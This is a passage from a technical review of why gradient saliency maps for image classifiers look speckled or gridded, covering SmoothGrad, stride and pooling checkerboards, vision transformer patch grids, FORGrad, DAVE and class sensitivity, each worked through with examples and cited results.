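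The experiments are more convincing. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with softplus, a version of ReLU with a rounded corner:

softplus(x) = ln(1 + exp(βx)) / β

A larger β makes the corner sharper, and softplus approaches ReLU as β grows without limit. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet), with ten random seeds for each dataset. They measured speckle by the average spatial frequency of each map, which is higher when brightness changes over shorter distances. The average frequency rose with β on every dataset. On Imagenette, it was 0.202 for softplus with β = 0.9 and 0.390 for ReLU, in the paper's units.

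This is good evidence that the sharp corners of ReLUs add to the speckle, at least in small networks. To make the comparison fair, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network at a set accuracy, which was only 60% on Imagenette. When they trained for longer, the smoother networks ended up less accurate, and the effect on the maps was less clear.

Depth had little effect on the speckle in these trained networks. Skip connections increased it slightly, and batch normalisation increased it a lot. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that the skip-connection result is hard to reconcile with the finding that skip connections reduce shattering, but they don't resolve the conflict. Both results could be right, because shattering concerns differences between inputs before training, while speckle concerns differences between pixels after it. If so, we can't cite Balduzzi and colleagues to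 explain speckle by depth. The theory also made a wrong prediction for a vision transformer, where replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, raised the average frequency slightly, from 0.239 to 0.248.

### Saturation hides evidence

A score is saturated when some feature has already raised it as far as that feature can. A single ReLU reproduces the one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues, in which the score rises to 1 and then stays flat:

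y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, so the gradient is 0 even though increasing x from 0 to 2 has raised y by 1. Integrated Gradients correctly attributes this increase to x by averaging the slope along the path. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives 1.

The same thing happens at the output if one differentiates a probability instead of a logit. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p is

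∇p = p(1 − p)(∇f₁ − ∇f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the gradient almost vanishes just when the network is most confident. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, give this as their reason for using logits. With two classes, though, the factor dims every pixel equally and leaves the pattern of the map as it was.

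Saturation is a good explanation for why evidence is missing from a map. If a gazelle's horns have already saturated the network's response, a small change to them may not affect the score, and the horns will look dark. Saturation doesn't explain why background pixels have nonzero derivatives, but it could make those pixels look brighter, because most software stretches each map to the full brightness range. If saturation cut the derivatives on the horns from 1 to 0.01, background pixels with derivatives of 0.02 would become the brightest in the map.

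Saturation is probably not the main cause of speckle, because Integrated Gradients is designed to correct for saturation and doesn't seem to give much cleaner maps. On the ReLU networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained on Imagenette, its maps had an average frequency of 0.396, slightly above the simple gradient's 0.390. The comparison is imperfect because Integrated Gradients usually multiplies by pixel values, which adds texture from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues also inspected 200 random images and found that SmoothGrad gave consistently more coherent maps than Integrated Gradients.

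### SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred score

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, is an obvious remedy if the gradient jumps around between nearby images. Let ε be normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value, and define a new score as the average of the old one over noisy copies of the image:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

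The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, which a computer can estimate from n noisy copies:

∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)] ≈ (1/n) · [∇S(x + ε₁) + … + ∇S(x + εₙ)]

Sarpong and Commey state the conditions for swapping the average and the derivative. A ReLU network meets them because its score has corners but no jumps, and the noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a corner. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the simple gradient of the blurred score S_σ rather than of the network's own score S.

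The derivative of a single ReLU jumps from 0 just below the corner to 1 just above it. Averaging over noisy inputs turns this jump into a slope, because the averaged derivative equals the probability that the noisy input is positive. With σ = 0.1, that probability is 0.84 for an input 0.1 above the corner and 0.16 for an input 0.1 below it. Fast ripples in the score fade even more, because averaging multiplies the derivative of a ripple sin(mx) by exp(−m²σ²/2). With the same σ, this factor is 0.61 when m is 10 and about 0.000004 when m is 50. The tiny ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret used to distort gradients, with m = 10,000, would vanish.

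The averaging has to keep the signs of the derivatives. If a pixel's derivative is +1 on half the noisy copies and −1 on the rest, the signed average is 0 and the pixel appears dark, whereas taking absolute values first gives an average of 1 and the pixel appears bright. Sarpong and Commey note that the absolute-value version is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

SmoothGrad averages a finite number of copies, so its map has some sampling error. If a pixel's derivative varies between copies with standard deviation s, the error of the average over n copies is about s/√n. This is 14% of s for 50 copies and 7% for 200, so halving the error takes four times the computation. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defines the sample average and the expected value separately. For a ReLU network, the average converges because the network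 has finitely many linear regions and its derivatives are therefore bounded, although *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) says it is unclear whether the average converges. The limit is the gradient of S_σ, so adding copies does not recover the gradient of S.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Bacha and George (2025) still used 10% noise and 50 copies in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*, object that people choose the noise level by hand or by rule of thumb, and that noise can push pixels outside their valid range, which adds more noise to the map. Half of the noisy copies of a pure white pixel are brighter than any real image can be. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025),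 in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, address the sampling error with SmoothDiff, which averages derivatives only at the nonlinear parts of the network. They report that it is more than a hundred times faster.

A SmoothGrad map shows which pixels the score is sensitive to on average, across copies of the image with visible grain. That can be more useful than sensitivity at a single point, but it is a different property. The raw gradient is the right map for seeing how the network responds to an invisible change to this exact photograph, and SmoothGrad may be wrong. SmoothGrad also does little about saturation unless the noise is large. In the example above, at x = 2, the average derivative is only 0.02 with σ = 0.5, because few noisy copies fall below 1.

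SmoothGrad can serve as a rough test of the discontinuity hypothesis. If the score is linear around the image, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so averaging doesn't remove any speckle. Anything SmoothGrad does remove must therefore vary between nearby noisy images. On the small ReLU networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues, SmoothGrad lowered the average spatial frequency by 27%, from 0.390 to 0.286. On the softplus networks the reduction was only 3%, which fits the idea that there were fewer sharp changes to remove. But on a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet it was just 6%. By this measure, most of the fine variation in that network's maps remains after averaging, although the maps may still look cleaner to people.

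Smilkov and colleagues weren't sure that SmoothGrad works for the reason they proposed. They suggested that the added noise might instead affect some textures more than others, and noticed that the method helped most when the object had a plain background.

### Training the same network again

A saliency map also depends on chance, because each network starts from random weights and sees its training images in random order. Two runs with the same design and data can reach the same accuracy with different weights, and therefore different gradients.

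Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette from different random starting weights, all to an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each validation image, they computed a simple gradient map from each network, then the mean and standard deviation of the 30 maps at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the overall size of the mean map divided by the overall size of the standard deviations. A ratio above 1 means that the average gradient map is larger overall than the variation between networks.

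For ResNet-18, the average ratio was 0.589, so the differences between networks were about 70% larger than the shared part. In terms of squared derivatives, the networks had only about a quarter in common. Woerl and colleagues ran the same comparison for other networks and methods on Imagenette:

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient map | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
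| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

SmoothGrad left most of the variation between networks in place. Woerl and colleagues applied it on top of Integrated Gradients, so the table doesn't show its effect on the simple gradient alone, and they tested it on only 50 images. Adding it to Integrated Gradients did not raise the ratio for any of the three networks on Imagenette, though it raised it a little on CIFAR-10. This is to be expected, since SmoothGrad averages over versions of the image rather than versions of the network.

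The differences went beyond fine speckle. For one photograph of a golf ball, a single network's map highlighted an area that had almost no overlap with the one highlighted in the mean map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so the examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

The variation comes from other random choices in training as well as from the starting weights. When Woerl and colleagues fixed the starting weights and left the other choices free, the ratio rose only from 0.694 to 0.830. On Fashion-MNIST, they trained 20 networks for each of many combinations of width and depth. Wider networks agreed more and deeper ones less, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling caused a large drop in agreement. The sharp corner of the ReLU can't be the whole cause, though, because the VGG-19 networks in the table used softplus and their simple gradient maps still had a ratio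 of only 0.585. Smoothing the activation function made single maps less speckled for Mehrpanah and colleagues, but it may not make different networks' maps agree.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, tested SmoothGrad on the simple gradient. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs, so the networks differed in their training data as well as in the randomness of training. They compared the 500 brightest pixels in the two networks' maps of the same image, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.061 for simple gradient maps and 0.122 for SmoothGrad maps, which averaged the gradients over 100 copies of the image with 15% noise. That corresponds to about 57 shared pixels out of 500 before smoothing and 109 after, so the two networks still disagreed about most of the brightest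 pixels.

More noise made the maps from different networks more alike, but moved each map further from its own network's raw gradient. Ye and Farnia prove bounds consistent with this, and their bound on the distance from the raw gradient grows in proportion to σ. They suggest less smoothing for debugging one network's mistake and more for using networks to learn about the data. Changing the training may work better than adjusting the smoothing. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compared networks with different random seeds and 10% of their training data swapped, and found that adversarial training improved agreement more than processing the maps afterwards.

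The direct remedy is to train many networks and average their maps. By the same square-root rule as before, averaging 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times, which would take ResNet-18 from 0.589 to above 3. Woerl and colleagues had in mind researchers who train a classifier on tissue samples to find out which features predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. For these researchers, anything that depends on the random start is noise, because it isn't a fact about tumours. But each of the 30 maps is the correct derivative for its own network. If a hospital uses one of those networks and wants to know why it misread a scan, it needs that network's map, and averaging it with the other 29 could hide the fault.

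## Which layers leave grids and checkerboards in the gradient?

Layers that skip positions, keep one value out of several, or cut the image into squares can each leave a regular grid in the gradient. This grid is a gradient artefact, because it comes from the architecture and can appear even where the image is blank. Retraining the network changes much of the gradient map, but it can't change the grid's spacing.

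### A checkerboard from a blank image

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input. At each stop it multiplies the values underneath by the weights and adds the products. The distance between stops is the stride. Many networks use a stride of 2 to halve the width and height of the output.

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, use a blank image to show how this produces a pattern. Every pixel is 1, and the kernel is two by two, with 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. On an image of four by four pixels, a stride of 2 gives four windows that don't overlap. If the score is the sum of the four outputs, each pixel's derivative is the one weight that multiplies it:

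| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

These derivatives are correct, since brightening a pixel whose derivative is −1 lowers the score. But the pixels are all alike, and their derivatives differ only because of their positions in the windows. With a stride of 1, the windows overlap, so every pixel away from the border is multiplied once by each of the four weights and has a derivative of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

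Taking absolute values would hide this pattern, because every entry would become 1, but not the pattern from a kernel with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Even equal weights can produce a grid if the windows overlap unevenly. When a kernel three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall in two windows and pixels 2, 4 and 6 in only one, so the derivatives alternate between 2 and 1. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced similar patterns in computer-generated images to deconvolution, an operation that enlarges a grid. Backpropagation through a strided convolution applies the same operation to the gradient.

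Herdt and colleagues tried three repairs. The simplest changes only the backward pass. At each strided layer after the first, it averages four copies of the gradient, each shifted by zero or one position down and zero or one across. In the example above, every pixel would get (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The predictions stay the same, but the map is no longer the network's exact derivative.

The second repair runs each of these layers on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs. This gives an exact gradient of the altered network, but the alteration lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.3% to 53.3%. The third repair replaces each layer with two stride-1 convolutions and a smooth shrinking step between them. The replacement is trained to reproduce the original layer's output, and it kept the accuracy at 73.1%.

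Herdt and colleagues measured the noise in each map by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. Across four networks, total variation fell by 19.5% with the backward repair, 21.8% with the averaged outputs and 12.6% with the trained replacement. Most of the variation remained, though some of it may be real edges. These maps were for hidden layers rather than the input image, and a checkerboard deep in a network doesn't always reach the pixels. In their ResNet-34 examples, which used a related method called DeepLift, the checkerboard was strong in the hidden layers, but the map at the input looked smooth even without a repair.

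### Max pooling picks one position

Pooling layers also shrink their input, but they have no weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and average pooling keeps the mean. Suppose a window holds the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a gradient of 1 arrives from the layer above. A tiny change to any value except 0.9 leaves the maximum unchanged, so max pooling passes back 0, 1, 0 and 0. Average pooling passes back 0.25 to every position.

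Max pooling thus leaves isolated spikes surrounded by zeros, at positions that depend on the image. If the third value rose above 0.9, it would receive the whole gradient instead. The convolutions closer to the input spread each spike out, but they may not smooth it away.

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues used Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of waves, to look for the layers responsible. A soft blob consists mostly of broad waves, or low frequencies, while a checkerboard needs very fine waves, or high frequencies. They measured the strength of each frequency in the gradient, averaged it over 1,000 images, and fitted a straight line to the averages from low to high frequencies. The more steeply the line falls, the less fine detail the gradient contains.

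As the gradient of a ResNet-50 passed backwards from the prediction to the image, its level of fine detail stayed fairly steady within each block of layers but jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights had a similar profile, so the jumps come from the network's design, not from training.

Muzellec and colleagues describe replacing both the max pooling and the strided convolutions in a ResNet with average pooling. The gradient then had much less fine detail, but because they changed both at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Some high-frequency content remained, which they suggest came from strides elsewhere.

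VGG-16 is a better test of max pooling, because all its convolutions have a stride of 1. Its gradients also gained high-frequency content at each max-pooling layer, whereas average pooling reduced it. The trained convolutions between the pooling layers smoothed the gradient somewhat. When Muzellec and colleagues varied the max-pooling stride, a stride of 1 added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, but going from 2 to 4 made little difference. Whether the layer skips positions seems to matter more than how many it skips.

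### Filtering out the fine waves

If fine waves in the gradient come mostly from the architecture, one can filter them out. Muzellec and colleagues do this with FORGrad (Fourier reparation of the gradients), which removes all waves finer than a cut-off, then passes the filtered gradient to the chosen explanation method.

They choose the cut-off separately for each combination of network and method. A cut-off of 224 means no filtering. They try progressively lower values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keep the one with the best average faithfulness score. This score is high if the class probability rises quickly when a map's brightest pixels are added first, and falls quickly when they are removed first. In one example, a cut-off of 80 turned the speckle into larger patches, 10 made the object's features stand out, and 5 gave a map too diffuse to be useful.

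The table gives faithfulness scores before and after filtering, measured on a different set of 1,280 photographs. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient map | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
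| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

Filtering clearly helped on ResNet-50. The best score there was 0.41, from RISE, which masks random parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. RISE took more than ten minutes to explain 100 images, while the filtered simple gradient took about a second. Filtering helped the vision transformer's simple gradient much less, and it made Integrated Gradients worse on ConvNeXt.

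FORGrad sets its cut-off to maximise the faithfulness score, which is also used to evaluate it. Testing on new photographs guards against a lucky choice of cut-off, but not against a flaw in the score. On a second measure, which compares the attributions of random sets of pixels with the effect of blanking them, FORGrad lowered the simple gradient's result from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this measure favours fine detail. Random scattered pixels scored 0.31 on it and random soft blobs only 0.14, while both scored near zero on faithfulness. So smoothness alone doesn't raise the faithfulness score. But blurring a map that is already roughly in the right place could still raise it, because the blur spreads attribution to other pixels on the same object.

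Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) later found smaller gains from FORGrad in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. It raised the faithfulness score of the simple gradient map from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. Their own method, Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce heatmaps, scored 0.607. Its high score is unsurprising because the training directly optimises faithfulness as measured by that score.

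The comparison also seems to mix two sets of results. Møller and colleagues label it as ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores match their averages over four networks. For ResNet-50 alone, they report 0.396 for the unfiltered gradient. Ra-NEM's 0.607 is its ResNet-50 score, and its four-network average is 0.494, so Ra-NEM's lead over filtered gradients is probably smaller than it looks. We also can't compare scores between the two papers, because the unfiltered gradient on a ResNet-50 gets 0.18 in one and 0.396 in the other.

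### Patches and windows in vision transformers

A vision transformer has its own grid. The common ViT-B/16 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 and multiplies the pixel values of every square by the same table of weights, W. This is the last step that the gradient passes through on its way back to the pixels. If g_kc is the derivative of the score with respect to component c of patch k's embedding, the derivative for the pixel value at position p in that patch is

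∂S/∂x_kp = Σ_c W_pc · g_kc

The weights W_pc depend on a pixel's position within its patch, but not on which patch it is in. In a simplified example, patches are four pixels long and have a single component with weights 3, 1, 1 and 1. If g is 2 for one patch and −1 for the next, the derivatives are 6, 2, 2, 2, −3, −1, −1, −1. In a map of absolute values, the first pixel of each patch is the brightest, and the derivatives jump from 2 to −3 at the boundary. Real patches have hundreds of components, which allow far more varied patterns, but this step still doesn't make the pattern continue smoothly from one patch to the next.

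The weights are also the same for every score, so maps for different classes or prompts can share the same grid.

ViT-B/16 cuts an image into patches and multiplies each by the same weights, which is a convolution with a stride of 16. When Bacha and George used this model to map how training images influence a prediction, the maps consistently showed a visible patchwork, which they attribute to the patch step. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that filtering helps transformers less because transformers have no max pooling or strides, though the patch step does use a stride.

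The spacing may better explain the small gain. A two-pixel checkerboard repeats 112 times across a 224-pixel image, and the patch grid repeats 14 times. A filter can therefore remove the checkerboard but leave the patch grid in place. A filter strong enough to remove the grid also blurs any real detail smaller than a patch.

The Swin transformer lets patches exchange information only within local windows, which it shifts between layers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that this restricts how the gradient moves across the image and can leave texture aligned with the windows. They measured the share of each gradient map's total brightness that fell on the object. It was 0.44 for ResNet-50 and 0.29 for Swin, compared with 0.18 for a random map. Windows can't be the whole reason for Swin's low score, because ViT-B/16 has no windows and scored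 0.30.

Swin's Grad-CAM heatmaps look blocky too, but only because they start as grids of seven by seven cells.

### DAVE splits the derivative in two

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace much of the instability in transformer gradients to a part of the derivative that they think an explanation should leave out. They write each layer as a transformation L(X) that depends on the input X and also acts on it. An attention layer is an example. It uses the patches to calculate how much each patch should draw from the others, then mixes the patches in those proportions. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

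- the effective transformation, which is what the layer does to this input with the proportions held fixed
- the operator variation, which is how the proportions themselves would change if the input changed

The second part can be far larger than the first, for the same reason that Srinivas and Fleuret's tiny ripple could distort gradients. Consider the function

f(x) = x · (1 + 0.01 sin 1000x)

It multiplies x by a number that always stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so f(x) is never more than 1% away from x. Its derivative is

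f′(x) = (1 + 0.01 sin 1000x) + 10x cos 1000x

The term in brackets, the effective transformation, stays close to 1. The last term, the operator variation, swings between about −10 and 10 near x = 1. The full derivative is 6.6 at x = 1 and −8.9 at x = 1.002. Wróbel and colleagues illustrate their argument with a similar toy function.

DAVE keeps the effective transformation and drops the operator variation by treating the attention proportions and similar quantities as constants during the backward pass. This would change nothing for a plain ReLU, whose multiplier of 0 or 1 is already constant except where its input is zero. The instability DAVE removes is therefore different from the jumps in ReLU networks.

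Dropping the operator variation can remove credit from inputs that affect the output. Suppose a layer outputs x₁ · x₂, where x₁ controls how much of x₂ passes through. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the gradient is (3, 2). If we treat x₁ as a constant, we get (0, 2), so x₁ receives no credit even though setting it to zero would make the output zero. In a transformer, a patch that matters because it directs attention to another patch could lose credit in the same way.

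The effective transformation still contains the patch grid, so DAVE averages over altered copies of the image. Each copy is randomly rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 10% of the image's width and height, and mirrored half the time. DAVE calculates a map for each copy and then reverses the alteration on the map. If the network responds to a dog's ear, that response moves with the ear and returns to its original place when the alteration is reversed. The patch grid stays fixed to the frame, so reversing the alterations puts it in a different place in each map, and averaging many maps blurs it away. The shifts are large enough to misalign the grid because they reach 22 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and a patch is only 16 pixels wide.

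The backward repair from Herdt and colleagues also averages over shifts, but it shifts only the gradient, which blurs the evidence along with the grid. DAVE shifts the image and recomputes the map each time, so evidence that moves with the image stays sharp.

DAVE also adds random noise to each copy, much as SmoothGrad does, and multiplies the average map by the pixel values. For standard transformers, the noise in the most heavily altered copies is stronger than what is left of the photograph. Those copies contain the photograph at half strength plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, on a scale where the pixel values of a typical photograph have a standard deviation of roughly 1.

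Wróbel and colleagues tested the maps by putting four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and making a map for each class in turn. They measured the percentage of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of that class, which would be 25% by chance. The four networks are vision transformers of the same size, trained in different ways.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
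|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| Best earlier method | 58.4 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

The general gradient methods were only a little better than chance, and SmoothGrad hardly improved on gradient times input. The best earlier methods were all designed for transformers, and DAVE beat them by 1 to 12 percentage points. A second test measured the percentage of positive attribution inside a box around the object. DAVE scored highest on three of the four networks, but on ViT-B it scored 78.6% while another method scored 80.8%.

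Wróbel and colleagues show the effect of each step on example images but score only the complete method, so we don't know whether the gain comes mainly from dropping the operator variation, from the shifts and rotations, or from the noise. DAVE also needs 50 copies of every image.

### Can filtering remove real evidence?

A smoothed map can be wrong about how the network's score responds to changes in the pixels. In the four-by-four example, the backward repair gives every pixel a derivative of 0.5. If all 16 pixels brighten by 0.01, the original and smoothed maps both correctly predict a rise of 0.08. But if only the four pixels with an original derivative of −1 brighten by 0.01, the score falls by 0.04, while the smoothed map predicts a rise of 0.02.

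Muzellec and colleagues tested for this kind of loss. They altered images slightly and compared the actual change in the output with the change the gradient predicted. Filtered gradients predicted it almost as well as unfiltered ones, and much better than shuffled gradients or zeros. They conclude that the high frequencies carry no information. But the result depends on the kind of alteration. Fine waves in the gradient can determine the prediction for a fine alteration, but have no effect on it for a broad, smooth one. The invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues used to train a classifier were at least partly fine alterations, and networks clearly respond to them.

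Deletion scores also suggest that smoothing loses useful information. The backward repair by Herdt and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison because it leaves the network unchanged. With DeepLift, it improved the insertion score by 0.8% but made the deletion score 16.2% worse, meaning the smoothed maps were less good at finding the pixels whose removal hurts the network most. Their trained replacement had the same problem, and Herdt and colleagues suggest this may be because a network with strides really depends on some pixels more than on their neighbours. If so, part of the checkerboard reflects real differences in how much the network depends on each pixel.

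FORGrad has a similar trade-off. When Muzellec and colleagues repeated their test with random noise in place of the removed pixels, filtering the simple gradient raised its insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.08 to 0.09. The deletion result is weaker evidence than it seems, because scattered maps tend to score better on deletion, so a filtered map could score worse just because it is smoother. In their control experiment, removing random scattered pixels gave a deletion score of 0.138, while removing random blobs gave 0.205.

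Smoothing may do the most harm on vision transformers. On a ViT, Møller and colleagues measured a faithfulness score of 0.456 for Integrated Gradients, although they found its maps hard to interpret. RISE and Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), which both produce smooth maps, scored 0.336 and 0.254. On their ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored lowest, at 0.397, compared with 0.568 for RISE and 0.484 for Grad-CAM++. They suggest that a transformer has less built-in tendency to treat neighbouring pixels together, so an explanation that forces them together may misrepresent it.

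A frequency filter can't separate fine texture from an artefact of similar frequency. If a network recognises a leopard partly by the grain of its fur, the filter may remove that evidence along with the checkerboard. Averaging over shifted images is more selective, because the fur moves with the image while the grid stays in place. But averaging can also leave out part of the reason for a network's output. A network with strides may classify a photograph correctly, then misclassify it after a one-pixel shift. The position of the grid is then part of the reason for the mistake, and a map averaged over shifts wouldn't show it.

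## Does a gradient map change when another class is explained?

A grid pattern caused by the architecture looks much the same whichever class a map explains, but evidence for a class should depend on the class. Researchers can look for this difference by explaining another class while keeping the image and the network fixed. Simonyan and colleagues presented the simple gradient map as specific to a given image and class. Class sensitivity is how much a map actually changes when the class does. Prompt variation, which came later, makes the same comparison by changing the text prompt instead of the class.

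### Random pairs of classes

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reports a class swap on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, Nie, Zhang and Patel picked two classes at random and drew a map for each class's logit in VGG-16. They measured the distance between the two maps as the square root of the summed squared differences, then averaged the distances. They did this for the simple gradient and for DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation, two related methods that give much cleaner pictures.

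The average distance was much larger for simple gradient maps than for the other two methods, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. In the example pictures of a tabby cat, the simple gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the maps from the other two methods showed almost the same cat for every class.

Nie and colleagues also made adversarial changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby" (a tall fur hat). The simple gradient map changed a lot, and the other two maps hardly changed. This is weaker evidence of class sensitivity because the image changed too, and simple gradients can change a lot after an invisible edit even when the predicted class stays the same.

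### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

The three methods differ only in how they treat ReLUs in the backward pass. If a is a unit's activation and R is the gradient that reaches it from the layer above, the unit passes back either R or zero:

| Method | Passes back R if |
|---|---|
| Simple gradient | a > 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | a > 0 and R > 0 |

Dropping the negative gradients seems harmless, but it largely removes the class from the calculation. Suppose a patch of the image has two pixels with values (2, 0), and four units are active on it. Each unit has a filter, which it multiplies by the patch, and a weight that connects it to each class score:

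| Unit | Filter | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

The simple gradient is the sum of all four filters, each multiplied by its weight. This gives (−1, −1) for class A and (−2, 2) for class B. Guided Backpropagation uses only the positive weights, so for either class it adds (1, 1) and (1, −1) to get (2, 0), which is the patch itself.

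The match is exact only because the weights in this example are convenient, but Nie and colleagues proved that a near match occurs in a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters. A unit is active only if its filter points at least partly in the direction of the patch. When we add up many active filters with positive weights, their other directions cancel and the patch remains. Repeating this at every position reproduces the image. The class affects only the weights, and once the negative weights are removed, the mixture of filters is about the same for every class. The simple gradient keeps weights of both signs, so the patch cancels too and the map is close to pure noise.

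The reconstruction also depends on convolutional filters being small, because a small patch has few directions that need to cancel out. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer does far worse. Even with 70,000 units and an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, Guided Backpropagation gave a poorer reconstruction than it did with a convolutional layer of 64 filters.

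DeconvNet's backward pass doesn't depend on whether a unit was active, so in the same simple network it produces noise. Max pooling makes up for this by usually selecting a position where the filter responded, which sends the gradient mostly to active units. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable picture instead of noise.

In a trained network, the reconstruction is only partial. The filters respond to edges and certain other patterns, so patches without those patterns disappear from the map. This removes much of the background and can make the method seem to have found the evidence for the class. To test this, Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers but gave random weights to its final, fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores. The Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the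 same.

### Maps that are far apart but look alike

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the simple gradient. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, and recorded which ReLUs were active and which positions max pooling selected. Keeping this record fixed, they started the backward pass from the most active output, from another chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all outputs. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly for the deepest layer. They concluded that the simple gradient marks whatever foreground object the network detects, regardless of which class is chosen.

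A second experiment by the same researchers supports their conclusion. They used simple gradient maps from AlexNet as the starting point for a standard program that cuts objects out of photographs. They tested it on 4,276 images from 445 categories, only 215 of which AlexNet had learned. The cut-outs overlapped with the true objects by 57.1% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), compared with 46.3% when the program started from a fixed blob. So the maps could help find objects that the network had no class for.

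*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) cites Mahendran and Vedaldi as showing that gradient maps for different classes look indistinguishable. Nie and colleagues cite the same Mahendran and Vedaldi paper to support the claim that the simple gradient is very sensitive to the class.

Both findings can be right, because two speckled maps can be far apart numerically and still look alike. Suppose the object covers four pixels and the derivatives elsewhere are zero:

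| | Derivatives on the object |
|---|---|
| Class A | 3, −3, 3, −3 |
| Class B | 3, 3, −3, −3 |

The distance between these maps is about 8.5, which is typically how far apart two unrelated random patterns would be if they had the same length as these maps (6, the square root of each map's summed squares). But the maps are identical when drawn with absolute values. In real maps the dots also vary in brightness, so the pictures would differ in detail, but a viewer would still see a similar cloud of dots over the same object.

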